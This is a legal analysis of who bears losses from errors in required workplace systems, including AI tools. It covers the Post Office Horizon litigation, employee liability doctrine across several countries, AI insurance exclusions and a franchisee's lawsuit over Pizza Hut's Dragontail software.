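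The claimants also asked the court to recognise 21 implied terms, which are obligations that a contract contains without stating them. The judge accepted 20, some of them in a narrower form. Seventeen followed from the duty of good faith. Under these, the Post Office had to keep accurate records and help find the cause of a shortfall. It could not conceal known bugs or how widely other subpostmasters were having the same trouble.

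Before demanding payment, the Post Office had to establish that it had suffered a genuine loss and carry out a reasonable and fair investigation. The effort could depend on the sum, so a £50 shortfall would need less work than one of £20,000.

Three of the terms did not depend on good faith. Fraser implied them because the contracts could not work properly without them:

- The Post Office had to provide adequate training and support, particularly when it introduced a new system.
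- Horizon had to be reasonably fit for purpose, including in the way it dealt with errors.
- The Post Office had to take reasonable care in tasks that could affect a branch's accounts.

A judge cannot add such a term merely because it would be fair, and has to consider what was necessary when the parties made the contract. For this reason, the judge in this case rejected the remaining proposal, which would have required the Post Office to claim shortfalls within a reasonable time.

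The Post Office, whose branches held about £643 million of its cash, warned at trial that the claimants' broad case, if right, was an "existential threat" to the way it ran its business. Its *Grounds of Appeal* (2019) argue that the contracts had worked "perfectly well" for thousands of subpostmasters over 20 years without a duty to investigate first. They add that no commercial party would accept such an onerous procedure for recovering its own money, least of all for shortfalls that nobody disputed.

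The Post Office had reason to worry about cash. It could not monitor more than 11,000 branches every day, and the judge accepted that some subpostmasters and assistants might be dishonest. But an investigation in proportion to the sum would still let it recover money that someone had taken, and an undisputed shortfall should need little investigation. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in November 2019.

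The change affected daily management as well as lawsuits. In an internal briefing, *Summary of the Common Issues Judgment*, the Post Office told staff that the written terms were no longer necessarily the whole obligation, and that every process had to be "auditable and defendable" as consistent with good faith.

### When a harsh term binds

An English court first asks whether a harsh term became part of the contract, and only then whether it is fair. In *Interfoto*, a leading case, a picture library charged £5 a day for each photographic transparency a customer returned late. The customer had 47, so the charge came to £235 a day before tax. The court held that a particularly onerous or unusual term binds the other party only if it was fairly brought to their attention, and harsher terms need clearer notice.

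Fraser did not object to clause 12 of the older contract, because it made subpostmasters liable only if they were at fault. The newer clause could make a subpostmaster owe very large sums, with no upper limit, for something entirely outside their control. He found it onerous and unusual, and the Post Office had given no specific notice of it.

Even so, the clause had become part of the contract, because subpostmasters had signed the newer terms and the Post Office had strongly suggested that they take legal advice first. Under English law, a person who signs a document is generally bound by it, even without having read it. A worker who signs an AI policy without reading it would also generally be bound by it, if the policy has contractual force.

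The claimants could still rely on the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. Section 3 applies when one party deals on the other's written standard terms. The party that wrote the terms cannot use one to justify performing the contract in a substantially different way from what the other reasonably expected, or not performing it at all, unless it proves that the term is reasonable.

The contract required the Post Office to pay subpostmasters for running their branches, and Fraser held that the Act covered a clause letting it claim money from them or reduce that pay. Judges are usually reluctant to apply the Act to companies of similar strength, but Fraser considered the Post Office far stronger than the subpostmasters and gave great weight to that inequality.

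According to the Post Office's *Common Issues Judgment*, a summary of the ruling's effect on subpostmasters' contracts, subpostmasters are now responsible for losses caused by their own or their assistants' negligence, carelessness or error. The contracts no longer include the clause on reimbursing the Post Office on demand.

The Post Office can no longer withhold a subpostmaster's pay during a suspension. Under the old terms, it could suspend someone over a disputed shortfall, stop their pay until the suspension ended, and keep the money even if it reinstated them. Few people could afford to contest a debt for long without that income.

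### A disputed £10,000

A subpostmaster's count might come to £10,000 less than Horizon's figure at the end of a four-week period. She searches the safe, goes through her receipts, and phones the helpline the same day to say that she does not accept the figure.

Under the Post Office's practice, she owes the £10,000 anyway. At most, she can expect time to pay, usually 12 months, which takes about £833 a month out of her pay. If the next period ends with another £6,000 missing, that adds £500 a month. Eventually the Post Office suspends her, either because the debt has grown too large for instalments or because it has lost patience. She can resign, but the Post Office will still pursue the debt. The claimants' barrister called this a "debt trap".

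As the judge read clause 12, a subpostmaster owes the Post Office for a shortfall only if it establishes that the money is really missing, investigates, and proves that she or an assistant made a mistake.

| What the evidence shows | Post Office's reading | Judge's reading of clause 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon counted a transaction twice | £10,000, unless she can prove the fault | nothing |
| She entered a £1,000 deposit as £10,000, and nobody can explain the other £1,000 | £10,000 | £9,000 |
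| Nobody can find the cause | £10,000 | nothing |

If the Post Office could prove the cash had disappeared from her safe, she would owe all of it under the strict clause on safe custody. The newer contract, before the judge applied the 1977 Act to it, would have made her pay for any real loss except one caused by an outsider's crime she could not have prevented. Even that contract would not have made her pay for a Horizon error.

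The last row will sometimes benefit a person who was careless or dishonest and left no trace. That is a drawback of the judge's approach, but the Post Office chose the system and could improve its records, while the subpostmaster could do neither. The row also matters for AI because even an employer with full access to the logs may be unable to explain why a model produced a wrong figure. Under a clause worded like clause 12, the employer would bear any resulting loss unless it could prove that the worker had been careless.

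### The bugs and their human cost

The contract ruling did not decide whether Horizon was reliable. The same judge decided that question in the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), known as the Horizon Issues judgment and handed down on 16 December. It answered 15 questions about the system, according to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020). The court found that Horizon had contained bugs, errors and defects that could create shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu could alter branch data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

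The Post Office had therefore based its demands on a false assumption about the software as well as a wrong reading of the older contract. The contract ruling did not depend on the bugs, because clause 12 would have required the Post Office to prove fault even if Horizon had been reliable.

The two sides settled in December 2019 for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left the claimants with only about £12 million. By then some had gone bankrupt and others had been to prison. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. In the first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, said that about 1,000 people had been convicted and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. By June 2025 the government had paid about £1 billion to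 more than 7,300 claimants, and Williams estimated that about 10,000 people were eligible. He criticised how the Post Office and its advisers had handled some claims, and left who was to blame for the scandal to a later volume.

### How far the ruling reaches

*Bates (No 3)* is one High Court judge's decision on two contracts. Other High Court judges will usually follow such a decision but do not have to, and the Court of Appeal's refusal to hear the case did not give it the authority of an appeal judgment. Courts in other countries apply their own tests for one-sided terms, such as the Canadian test in *Uber v Heller*.

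The duty of good faith may be the hardest part to apply to other workers. It rested on a long relationship in which subpostmasters had often invested heavily, and someone hired through an app for an afternoon would struggle to show anything similar. A company can also prevent the duty from arising by writing terms inconsistent with it, which Fraser accepted would be "the end of the matter".

A further problem for employees is that section 3 of the 1977 Act gives them little help. The Court of Appeal considered it in *Commerzbank v Keen*, a dispute over a trader's bonus, and held that the bank had not employed the trader on its standard terms of business, because its business was banking. Fraser distinguished that case because running branches through subpostmasters was part of the Post Office's business. A clerk whose employment contract required repayment of AI losses probably could not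 use section 3 and would have to rely on the separate rules on what employees owe their employers.

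## When an employer claims its loss from an employee

English law on what an employee owes an employer rests largely on a case about an accident in a slaughterhouse yard. In January 1949 Martin Lister, a lorry driver for the Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company, reversed into his father, whom the company employed as his assistant. The father sued the company, which was vicariously liable for the son's negligence, and won £1,600 and costs. The company's insurers paid, then sued the son for the money. In December 1956 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that he owed it.

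### A driver sued in his employer's name

The insurers relied on subrogation, under which an insurer that has paid a claim takes over its customer's rights against whoever caused the loss. The insurers sued in the company's name without its consent, according to the Ministry of Labour and National Service's official committee report on the case, *Lister v. The Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company Limited* (1959). The managing director testified that it had never occurred to him that his drivers would be personally responsible. Commercial Motor's *Lords Reject Lorry Driver's Appeal* (1956) reported that Lister owed the £1,600 plus more than £400 in costs.

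All five judges agreed that an employee implicitly promises to work with reasonable care and that Lister had broken that promise. They disagreed about whether his contract also contained an unwritten term protecting him, for example by requiring the company to keep him insured.

In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage Co Ltd*, Viscount Simonds said that for nearly 200 years courts had disregarded insurance when deciding what two parties owed each other. An implied term also had to be "precise and obvious", and the contract worked without one protecting the driver. Lord Morton saw no way to limit such a term to lorry drivers, since a crane driver in a factory could ask for the same protection.

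Lord Radcliffe, dissenting, reasoned that because the law made third-party motor insurance compulsory, cover for the driver was a term of the job. Lord Somervell agreed that the employer had to make sure the driver was protected. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Denning had gone further, arguing that the insurers had set their premium expecting to bear such losses themselves, and that a business that profits from a machine should pay for the accidents the machine causes.

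The dissenters better described what the driver and the company had expected, since both had assumed that the insurance would pay. The ruling also had the odd result that Lister owed money because his father had sued the company rather than him. Commercial Motor's *The Driver Always Pays!* (1957) pointed out that the company's motor policy had an extension covering its drivers. On its reading of that policy, the insurers would have had to pay for Lister if his father had sued him directly.

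### Why insurers hold back

In 1953, the year they sued Lister, some British insurers had already made a "gentleman's agreement" not to sue an insured employer's staff over damages paid to a fellow employee unless the employer consented. The agreement did not cover cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. By 1959 most insurers in that market had accepted it.

Insurers and employers had commercial reasons to limit claims against staff. The committee found that they knew regular claims would badly damage industrial relations and the insurers' relations with their customers. The sums were also hard to collect. In one Sunderland case, a court ordered a crane driver to repay £110 at £1 a month, which would have taken more than nine years.

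The committee found only four reported cases in which employers had won such money from employees, and a handful of others. In at least one of the four, the employer was trying to collect from another insurer that covered the employee. The committee thought that no reasonable employer would make a worker pay for ordinary carelessness, and that an employer would probably have already dismissed a worker for serious misconduct and would not waste time on a lawsuit. It concluded that the ruling had not exposed "a practical problem" and recommended no legislation.

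That conclusion depended on employers and insurers continuing to refrain from claiming against employees. The 1953 agreement also covered only employers' liability policies, which pay for injuries to staff. A wrong AI output is more likely to harm a customer, and the agreement does not cover that harm.

English judges have since narrowed the effect of *Lister* without overruling it. In *Morris v Ford Motor Co* (1973), a cleaning contractor had promised to reimburse Ford for losses arising from its work at a Ford factory. After one of Ford's employees carelessly injured a cleaner, the contractor accepted that it owed Ford the money and tried to recover it from that employee. A majority of the Court of Appeal refused to allow this. The case could help a worker if an AI supplier or a customer reimburses the employer for an error and then tries to use the employer's rights against the worker.

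New South Wales passed an Act in 1982 to protect employees from their employers' claims. The NSW Law Reform Commission's *Memorandum and draft report* proposed extending the Act because workers' compensation law could still make employees contribute. Australia's federal insurance law stops an insurer from using an employer's rights against an employee unless the employee's misconduct was serious or wilful.

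### Two duties in agency law

American law starts from two duties that can conflict. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that courts often follow but are not bound by, treats employees as one kind of agent. Under section 8.08, an agent owes the principal the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. An agent with special skills must meet the standard normal for agents with those skills. An accountant who passes on a wrong tax figure from an AI tool would therefore be held to a higher standard than a receptionist who did the same.

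In return, section 8.14 requires the principal, unless the parties agree otherwise, to reimburse payments the agent was authorised to make and to cover "a loss that fairly should be borne by the principal". The Supreme Court of Mississippi quotes the section in full in *General American Life Insurance Company v. Stephen McCraw* (2007).

Stephen McCraw sold one of General American's life insurance policies to a customer who later sued them both for fraud. The company refused to defend him, and he asked the court to make the company cover his losses. The judges let a jury decide whether the company should in fairness bear them. If McCraw won, he could recover the legal costs he had actually and reasonably incurred, which he put at about $44,000, but not damages for distress or punitive damages.

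The court also noted an exception in the Restatement's commentary, under which a principal need not cover losses caused "solely" by the agent's own wrongful acts. If an employer chose an unreliable AI tool and gave staff two minutes to check each result, a worker can argue that the loss did not come solely from their own carelessness.

Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2024) gives students a similar problem, in which an agent damages his own drill by exactly following a bad repair manual that a bicycle shop gave him. He has a strong claim under Section 8.14 because he did what the shop told him to. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) includes the related duty to obey a principal's lawful instructions. An employee whose employer requires an AI tool has to use it, and the employer should fairly bear a loss from using it properly.

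If the employee was careless and the employer blameless, the duty of care usually prevails. In *Fireman's Fund American Insurance Companies v. Turner* (1971), Oregon's highest court accepted that an employer held liable only because of an employee's negligence may seek reimbursement from the employee. New Mexico's model jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Vicarious liability; indemnity between tortfeasors*, still gives a blameless principal the same right against an agent. State courts amended it for cases pending or filed on or after 31 December 2025, with a note that judges are to adapt it for employers and employees.

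In Minnesota, by contrast, employers generally cannot sue employees for negligence, though they can for intentional misconduct, wilful neglect or bad faith, according to *Are Employees Liable to Their Employers for Negligence?*, a guide on a Minnesota lawyer's website. The legal scholar Neyers argues that vicarious liability exists because the employer has impliedly promised to cover employees for harm they cause in the course of its business. If he is right, the court in *Lister* was wrong to find that the implied promise ran from employee to employer.

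### How much of €50,000 an employee would owe

Suppose a company installs warehouse shelving, and an employee asks its AI system how much weight a client's shelves can hold. The system answers 2,000 kg, but the real limit is 1,200 kg. The employee passes the figure on, the shelves collapse, and the company pays the client €50,000 for ruined stock. The employee earns €3,000 a month before tax, so the loss equals nearly 17 months' pay.

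The employee would not be at fault if the system had misread data that only it could open, because the employee could not have noticed the error. Misreading one row when comparing the answer with the manufacturer's table would be a slight slip. Checking a few of the figures and assuming the rest were right would be ordinary negligence. It would be gross negligence to send the figure unread when the software had marked it "unverified" and a colleague had warned that it looked far too high.

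| Employee's fault | England | Germany | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Slight | up to €50,000 | nothing | probably nothing | nothing |
| Ordinary | up to €50,000 | a share | uncertain | nothing |
| Gross | up to €50,000 | usually all, unless far out of proportion to pay | up to €50,000 | up to €50,000 |

England has the harshest rule on paper, because an employer can claim its whole loss for any breach of the employee's duty of care. An employer that was also at fault would normally recover less. In *Jones v Manchester Corporation* (1952), a newly qualified doctor gave a patient a fatal anaesthetic without proper supervision. The Court of Appeal put 80% of the responsibility on the hospital board and 20% on her. If a court divided responsibility for the shelves in the same way, the employee would owe €10,000.

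An English employee might also argue that the task was outside the job they had promised to do with care. In *Harvey v O'Dell*, a storekeeper crashed his own motorcycle on a work journey, injuring a colleague. The judge refused to imply a promise to reimburse the employer, because the man was not employed as a driver. But the judge let the employer recover everything from the man's estate under a separate statute on sharing liability, so the argument may do little to protect an employee by itself.

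German labour courts divide the loss between employer and employee according to the employee's degree of fault. The Federal Labour Court developed this scale from section 254 of the Civil Code, which reduces a claim when the claimant contributed to the damage, and since 1994 has applied it to all work done for the employer's business. An employee owes nothing for the slightest negligence and normally everything for intentional harm. For ordinary negligence, the court weighs the danger of the task, the size of the loss, the employee's pay and position, and whether the employer could have insured the risk. Splitting a €50,000 loss equally would cost the employee €25,000. If that were more than eight months' pay, a court might well set a lower share.

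Even a grossly negligent employee does not always have to pay for the full loss. In 2010 the court heard the case of a cleaner at a radiology practice who had tried to silence an alarm on an MRI scanner and pressed the wrong button, shutting down its magnet. Repairs alone cost about €31,000. She earned €320 a month, and the court upheld a ruling that limited her liability to a year's pay, €3,840. A year's pay for the employee in the example would be €36,000. The court applies no fixed ceiling, so an employee in another case could owe more or less than a year's pay.

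Under section 619a of the Civil Code, a German employer has to prove the employee's fault. An employment contract also cannot give staff less protection than the scale does, so a clause making them repay the loss from every AI error they approve would be invalid.

California Labor Code section 2802 requires an employer to reimburse employees for "necessary expenditures or losses" that follow directly from doing their job, and section 2804 voids any waiver of that right. This helps most when an outsider sues the employee. If the client sued the employee over the shelves, the employer would generally have to cover the employee's legal costs and any damages.

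An employer can sue its own employee under section 2865, which makes an employee liable for a "culpable degree of negligence". The Code does not define that phrase, so the entry in the table is uncertain.

Taking the money out of wages is harder still. Section 221 forbids employers from taking back wages they have paid. The state's wage orders, which regulate pay and conditions by industry, allow deductions for cash shortages, breakages or lost equipment only if the employee was dishonest, acted wilfully or was grossly negligent. Compensation for a client's ruined stock does not fit easily into any of those categories of loss. The employer would probably have to sue and prove its case.

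Article 1191 of China's Civil Code makes an employer liable when its staff harm someone in the course of their work. After paying, the employer may recover the money only from an employee who acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The article doesn't set the amount, so courts can award only part of the loss.

Article 1191 covers harm to outsiders. When the employer itself suffers the loss, as with a badly priced quote, Chinese wage rules from 1994 let it claim compensation from the employee if the employment contract provides for this. The employer may deduct at most 20% of the employee's wages each month and must leave at least the local minimum wage. At the 20% limit, the employee in the example would pay €600 a month and take about seven years to clear a debt of €50,000.

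Poland's Labour Code caps an employee's liability for unintentional damage at three months' pay, which is €9,000 in this example.

### Whether the employee could have noticed

In each system, the result depends on what the employee could have known when passing on the figure. An employee who misses an error looks careless if the table was on their screen, but unlucky if it was locked in the supplier's software. Checking only a sample of the figures is hard to excuse if the employee had an hour to spare, but it may be all that a careful person could do in two minutes.

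Employers can affect an employee's degree of fault by writing rules. If a rule specifically requires staff to compare every load limit with the manufacturer's table, an employee who ignores it looks more at fault, and rightly so if staff have the table and the time. A general order to check everything makes much less difference.

A sign-off can also count against the employee. Someone who forwarded an AI's figure without comment may have been careless, but someone who recorded "checked against manufacturer's data" without opening the data also made a false statement. German law limits the effect of this on liability, because the Federal Labour Court considers the employee's attitude to the harm as well as to the broken rule. An employee who knowingly skips a check has not necessarily intended the resulting harm.

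No reported decision in any of the four systems appears to have applied these rules to an AI error that an employee passed on. In The Jerusalem Post's *The employee relied on AI and made a mistake*, the lawyer Noa Rubin writes that Israeli law does not explicitly settle who is responsible. She doubts that the burden will stay on employees alone, since employers benefit from the time AI saves. In Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja nie przejmuje odpowiedzialności za obowiązki pracownika* (2026), on Polish law, the questions are whether the worker had both the duty and the means to verify the result, and whether the employer had organised the use of AI properly. Courts elsewhere will probably ask similar questions, because existing negligence law already raises them.

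### Why contractors usually lack this protection

A freelance engineer who gave the client the same figure would probably owe far more than an employee. The German scale, section 2802 and Article 1191 all protect employees or people in a similar position. They rest on much the same reasoning as vicarious liability, which is that the employer controls the work and profits from it. The Restatement defines an employee by the principal's right to control "the manner and means" of the work. A contractor who controls those things, sets a price and can buy insurance is expected to carry the risk.

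Under Article 1193 of China's Civil Code, a customer who orders work from an independent contractor is not liable for harm the contractor causes to others, unless the customer was at fault in its order, its instructions or its choice of contractor. The freelancer, unlike an employee, would normally have to pay the €50,000 even for ordinary negligence.

Contractors can also be agents, in which case they benefit from the principal's duty to indemnify agents under section 8.14 of the Restatement. But that section applies "unless otherwise agreed", and companies often require contractors to indemnify them instead. If the freelancer had guaranteed the load limit, the client would not have to prove carelessness.

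The reasoning is weak for a contractor who has to use the company's own AI system at a speed the company sets. Such a worker has little more control than an employee and may earn less. The label in the contract does not always determine the worker's legal status, since courts in many countries look at how the parties actually work. Contractors can gain the statutory protections if a court reclassifies them as employees, but they usually have to bring a claim.

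### What insurance covers

Most of these disputes never arise, because an insurer pays for the loss. A company's general liability policy covers injury to outsiders and damage to their property. It commonly insures employees for their work too, and an insurer normally cannot use subrogation to recover what it paid from someone insured under the same policy. Professional liability insurance covers financial losses from bad advice or faulty services, and many such policies also include staff. A worker's own household policy is little help because it usually excludes claims arising from their work.

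In January 2026 American insurers became able to add new exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, published the optional exclusions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation and some copyright claims. If the shelving company had bought a policy in the United States with the broad exclusion, its insurer could refuse to pay for the ruined stock.

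Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models a firm subject to the exclusions as having only its own capital to back its promises. That fairly describes a firm whose insurer adopts the broad wording and that finds no other cover. It overstates the effect on the whole market, because insurers don't have to use the exclusions and some sell policies written specifically for AI risks. The paper is theoretical and does not count how many policies contain the exclusions.

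Losing insurance cover does not by itself make the employee liable, but it removes some of the employer's reasons for not claiming against the employee. A company that has paid €50,000 from its own funds has more to gain from a claim than one whose insurer paid. The loss of cover could also weaken the employee's legal arguments. The dissenters in *Lister* would have protected a driver because insurance was compulsory or customary, and the 1959 committee doubted that this reasoning would help where an employer had no insurance and none was customary. German courts consider whether the employer could have insured the risk, so an employer that could not find AI cover might persuade a court to give the employee a larger share of the loss.

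The employee is most exposed if the client sues them personally and the employer has gone bankrupt. California law still entitles the employee to reimbursement, and German law similarly entitles them to have the employer take over its share of the claim, but neither right is worth much if the company has no money. Because of the AI exclusion in the company's policy, the employee may also be uninsured, and would then have to defend the €50,000 claim alone.

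## Pizza Hut and Dragontail: software a franchisee must use

A franchisee bears its own losses, as a contractor does, but must follow the brand's rules, which can now include using AI software. On 6 May 2026 Chaac Pizza Northeast, which runs 111 Pizza Hut restaurants in the eastern United States, sued Pizza Hut for at least $100 million. It alleges that Dragontail, an AI system the brand required it to use, slowed its deliveries and drove away customers.

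### The brand's rules and the owner's losses

A franchisee pays for the premises, equipment and staff, and usually also pays the brand a royalty, which is a percentage of sales, not profit.

Suppose a restaurant sells $1 million of pizza a year and pays the brand a 6% royalty. Software the brand requires slows deliveries, and sales fall by 10%. The brand loses $6,000 in royalties. The owner loses $100,000 in sales and saves perhaps $40,000 on ingredients and delivery, plus the $6,000 royalty, but still has to pay the rent and most of the wages. That leaves the owner $54,000 worse off, nine times the brand's loss. The brand has good reason to choose software carefully, because it would lose a great deal if the software failed at every restaurant, but it has much less reason to fix a fault that hurts one owner.

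Brands need common rules, because a customer who gets a cold pizza in one city may stop ordering in another. Their contracts usually give them wide powers. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Franchising and Associated Legal Issues* (Britt, Hall and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the industry's trade association, gives a typical American clause that lets the brand change its system "in its sole discretion" and makes the franchisee bear all the costs. The paper also cites *Bores v Domino's Pizza* (2008), in which a federal appeals court let Domino's require franchisees to buy and use only its custom-designed computer system.

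The owner usually indemnifies the brand as well. If a customer slips on a wet floor and sues them both, the owner pays for the brand's lawyers and any damages against it. Texas courts enforce a promise to cover another party's own negligence only if the contract states it specifically and conspicuously. A general promise to cover claims "arising from the restaurant" might therefore not cover an injury caused by the brand's careless design of its software.

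Pizza Hut has enforced its contracts in court before. In *Pizza Hut v Pandya*, a federal judge in Texas awarded it more than $6.6 million plus legal costs and rejected the franchisees' counterclaims, according to Haynes Boone, the law firm that represented Pizza Hut. The firm says the award included unpaid fees and "indemnity fees", and that an appeals court upheld the ruling in full.

### When the brand answers to outsiders

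A brand is not usually vicariously liable for wrongs in a franchised branch, but American courts make exceptions where the brand had enough control. The leading Californian case is *Patterson v Domino's Pizza* (2014). Taylor Patterson, a teenager who worked for a Domino's franchisee, sued the franchisee and Domino's, alleging that an assistant manager had sexually harassed her.

California's Supreme Court ruled for Domino's by four votes to three. Domino's had detailed standards for food, uniforms and deliveries, but the majority held that these did not make it responsible for how the franchisee's staff treated each other. A brand can be liable for such conduct only if it has kept or taken a general right to control matters such as hiring, supervision, discipline and the staff's daily behaviour. The dissenting judges thought a jury should interpret the evidence that a Domino's representative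 had told the owner to get rid of the assistant manager.

Courts in several other states ask whether the brand had the right to control the part of the business that caused the harm. In *Kerl v Dennis Rasmussen* (2004), a jail inmate on work release left his shift at a franchised Arby's and shot two people. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that Arby's was not liable, because it did not control how the franchisee supervised its staff. In *Miller v McDonald's* (1997), a customer of an Oregon franchisee bit into a sapphire in a Big Mac. McDonald's prescribed in detail how the franchisee handled and prepared food, so the appeals court let a jury decide whether McDonald's was responsible.

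Required software could strengthen an injured person's case under either test. If the brand's system allows six minutes for a ten-minute delivery and the franchisee's driver hits a cyclist while speeding, the cyclist can argue that the brand controlled the deadline. In California, a system that schedules, ranks and disciplines staff would resemble daily supervision much more than a recipe does.

Chaac is suing Pizza Hut for breach of contract, not for harm to an outsider, so the result depends mainly on what Pizza Hut promised.

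### What Chaac's managers could no longer do

The main account of the dispute is Chaac Pizza Northeast's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* (2026), whose allegations no court has tested. Chaac's restaurants offer only takeaway and delivery. To deliver orders placed through Pizza Hut's website and app, they rely entirely on drivers from DoorDash, the only delivery company Pizza Hut had approved. Chaac says that it asked to add Uber Eats in 2022 or 2023 and that Pizza Hut refused.

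Before Dragontail, Chaac's managers typed orders into a DoorDash tablet to request a driver. They could also stop drivers with low ratings from collecting orders. Yum! Brands, then Pizza Hut's parent company, bought Dragontail in 2021. The software connects the kitchen, the ordering system and the delivery company.

Chaac alleges that this connection let DoorDash see when each pizza went into the oven and when the next orders would be ready. Drivers began waiting up to 15 minutes to collect several orders at once, a practice the industry calls stacking. They could also see which customers had tipped badly or were paying cash, and often declined those orders, which then went to replacement drivers who arrived late. Chaac says the required training taught its managers to enter orders but not to manage DoorDash under the new system.

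Pizza Hut measures "rack time", the time between a pizza leaving the oven and leaving the building, and requires at least 55% of orders to have a rack time of less than five minutes. Suppose one pizza comes out at 6.00 and another at 6.12, and a driver waits to take both. The second leaves immediately, but the first has sat for 12 minutes. If drivers paired every order like this, only 50% would meet the limit and the restaurant would fail the standard.

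This could happen even when the AI's predictions were right, because an accurate forecast of the next pizza makes it worthwhile for a driver to wait. Chaac says Dragontail was meant for restaurants with their own drivers and DoorDash as a backup. Its complaint is therefore about poor fit and about who could see the information. The managers needed a way to hide upcoming orders from drivers or refuse drivers who waited, and checking the software's output more carefully would not have given them either.

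### The figures before and after

Chaac's figures show a steep decline:

| Chaac's allegation | Before Dragontail | After Dragontail |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered within 30 minutes | more than 90% | about 50% |
| Rack time | under 5 minutes | up to 20 minutes |
| Delivery time | 30 minutes | more than 45 minutes |
| New York City sales | up 10.19% year on year | down 9.78% (third quarter of 2024) |
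| Maryland and Washington, DC, sales | up 14.33% (previous 36 months) | down 1.1% |
| Pennsylvania sales | up 7.22% (previous 36 months) | down 0.43% |

Even after this decline, Chaac could have met one of Pizza Hut's main speed standards, which requires only 40% of orders to arrive within 30 minutes. Another allows no more than 20% to take over 45 minutes. Chaac says its deliveries became much slower than the minimum standards allow, but does not give the share that took over 45 minutes.

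The sales figures are also hard to compare. If the 14.33% is total growth over three years, it is about 4.6% a year, and Pennsylvania's 7.22% is about 2.4%. The declines after Dragontail would then be much smaller than they appear in the table. Chaac's sales outside New York ended up close to the chain's average, which Chaac puts at a fall of roughly 1% in 2025, but its New York sales fell by about 10% that year. Chaac will have to explain why the same software hurt sales so much more there.

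### The clauses Chaac relies on

To win, Chaac has to prove that Pizza Hut broke a promise in their February 2020 franchise agreement and that the breach caused Chaac's losses. Chaac also has to show that it kept its own side of the contract or had a legal excuse.

In section 10.01 of the agreement, Chaac promises to provide "Adequate Delivery Service", which the agreement calls essential. Chaac must comply strictly with Pizza Hut's speed standards and use the technology Pizza Hut specifies. It argues that Pizza Hut broke the agreement by requiring a tool that made those standards harder to meet. The argument is strong on fairness, but section 10.01 contains no promise that the technology will work. Chaac also has no ruling like the one in the subpostmasters' case, which implied a term that the system they had to use be reasonably fit for purpose.

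Chaac's best clause is section 6.04, which lets Pizza Hut change the system "in the exercise of our reasonable business judgment". A court can review that judgment for reasonableness more easily than it could review a decision left to the brand's "sole discretion". But under section 37.01, Pizza Hut is to consider the long-term interests of the system overall. About 6,500 of its restaurants were in the delivery programme, so software that helped most of them and hurt Chaac's 111 could still be a reasonable choice.

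Chaac has a better argument about what happened after the rollout. Section 6.04 also lets Pizza Hut vary its standards for a particular restaurant because of its "existing business practices", such as having no drivers of its own. If Pizza Hut saw deliveries slow down and never considered an adjustment, its judgment looks less reasonable. But the clause doesn't require Pizza Hut to make exceptions.

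The court would need to know whether Pizza Hut had tested Dragontail in restaurants without drivers, and what it did with the results. Britt and colleagues recommend piloting new technology and consulting a council of franchisees. Evidence that Pizza Hut did either would help its defence.

Section 7.04 gives franchisees only a weak claim to support. Pizza Hut "may from time to time" offer help that it considers advisable, and its consultations depend on staff being available. Chaac says it asked for help repeatedly and got none. Even if Pizza Hut did ignore a struggling franchisee, that may be poor management rather than a breach of this clause.

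The agreement's exact wording matters even more if Texas law governs it. Delaware, unlike Texas, implies a duty of good faith into every contract, according to a staff summary in the Texas Business Court's *Opinions*. Britt and colleagues write that even where American courts recognise the duty, it has generally not stopped changes intended to benefit a whole franchise system. In 2024 they knew of no American decision applying the duty to AI.

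Courts are also reluctant to add limits that the contract leaves out. *2026 Judicial Update & Legal Trends* (Chernow, Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 ruling against the owner of a Holiday Inn in Michigan, who complained about competition from cheaper Holiday Inn Express hotels nearby. The contract expressly let the brand license those hotels, and the court dismissed the claims.

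Ryan Palmer, a franchise lawyer interviewed by Food On Demand, expects any precedent from Chaac's case to concern how a brand introduces technology, including training and accommodations for individual owners, rather than whether the brand may require it. That seems likely, since Chaac's strongest arguments are about what Pizza Hut did once the software was in use.

### What else could have reduced sales

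Chaac calls Dragontail the only significant change in its business, but its petition also describes Pizza Hut replacing Chaac's DoorDash contract with a national one. Chaac says this took away key means of managing and communicating with drivers. That change could have slowed deliveries even without Dragontail. Pizza Hut might still be liable, because it also made this decision, but Chaac would have to show that the new DoorDash arrangement broke the franchise agreement.

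The whole chain was struggling too. PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates Pizza Hut's sales decline to the end of 2023 and notes weak demand for pizza overall. Rogelberg (2026), in *Pizza Hut franchisee claims $100 million losses from 'cascading operational breakdowns'*, reports that the chain's same-store sales fell 4% in the last quarter before the lawsuit, though stronger sales abroad offset the drop. PBS NewsHour's *Pizza Hut, struggling with delivery competition, sold for $2.7 billion* (2026) mentions growing competition and outdated restaurants.

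These problems could explain a decline of a few percentage points, but hardly New York's swing from 10% growth to a 10% fall. The swing could have a local cause. For example, New York City began enforcing minimum pay for app delivery workers in December 2023, which made deliveries there more expensive.

Pizza Hut completed the rollout in different states at different times in 2023 and 2024, which offers a way to separate the explanations. If Dragontail caused the delays, delivery times in each market should have worsened soon after that market began using it, whereas a general slump would have affected all the markets at about the same time. An expert could also compare Chaac's restaurants with nearby Pizza Huts that had their own drivers. Order logs would be better evidence than sales, because they could show whether drivers started waiting for second orders.

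Chaac says Pizza Hut imposed Dragontail over Chaac's objections, but also that it only recently discovered that the software had caused the decline in its sales. Both can be true if Chaac disliked Dragontail but did not connect it with the decline. Pizza Hut can still ask how it was supposed to recognise a problem that Chaac had missed even with managers in the restaurants.

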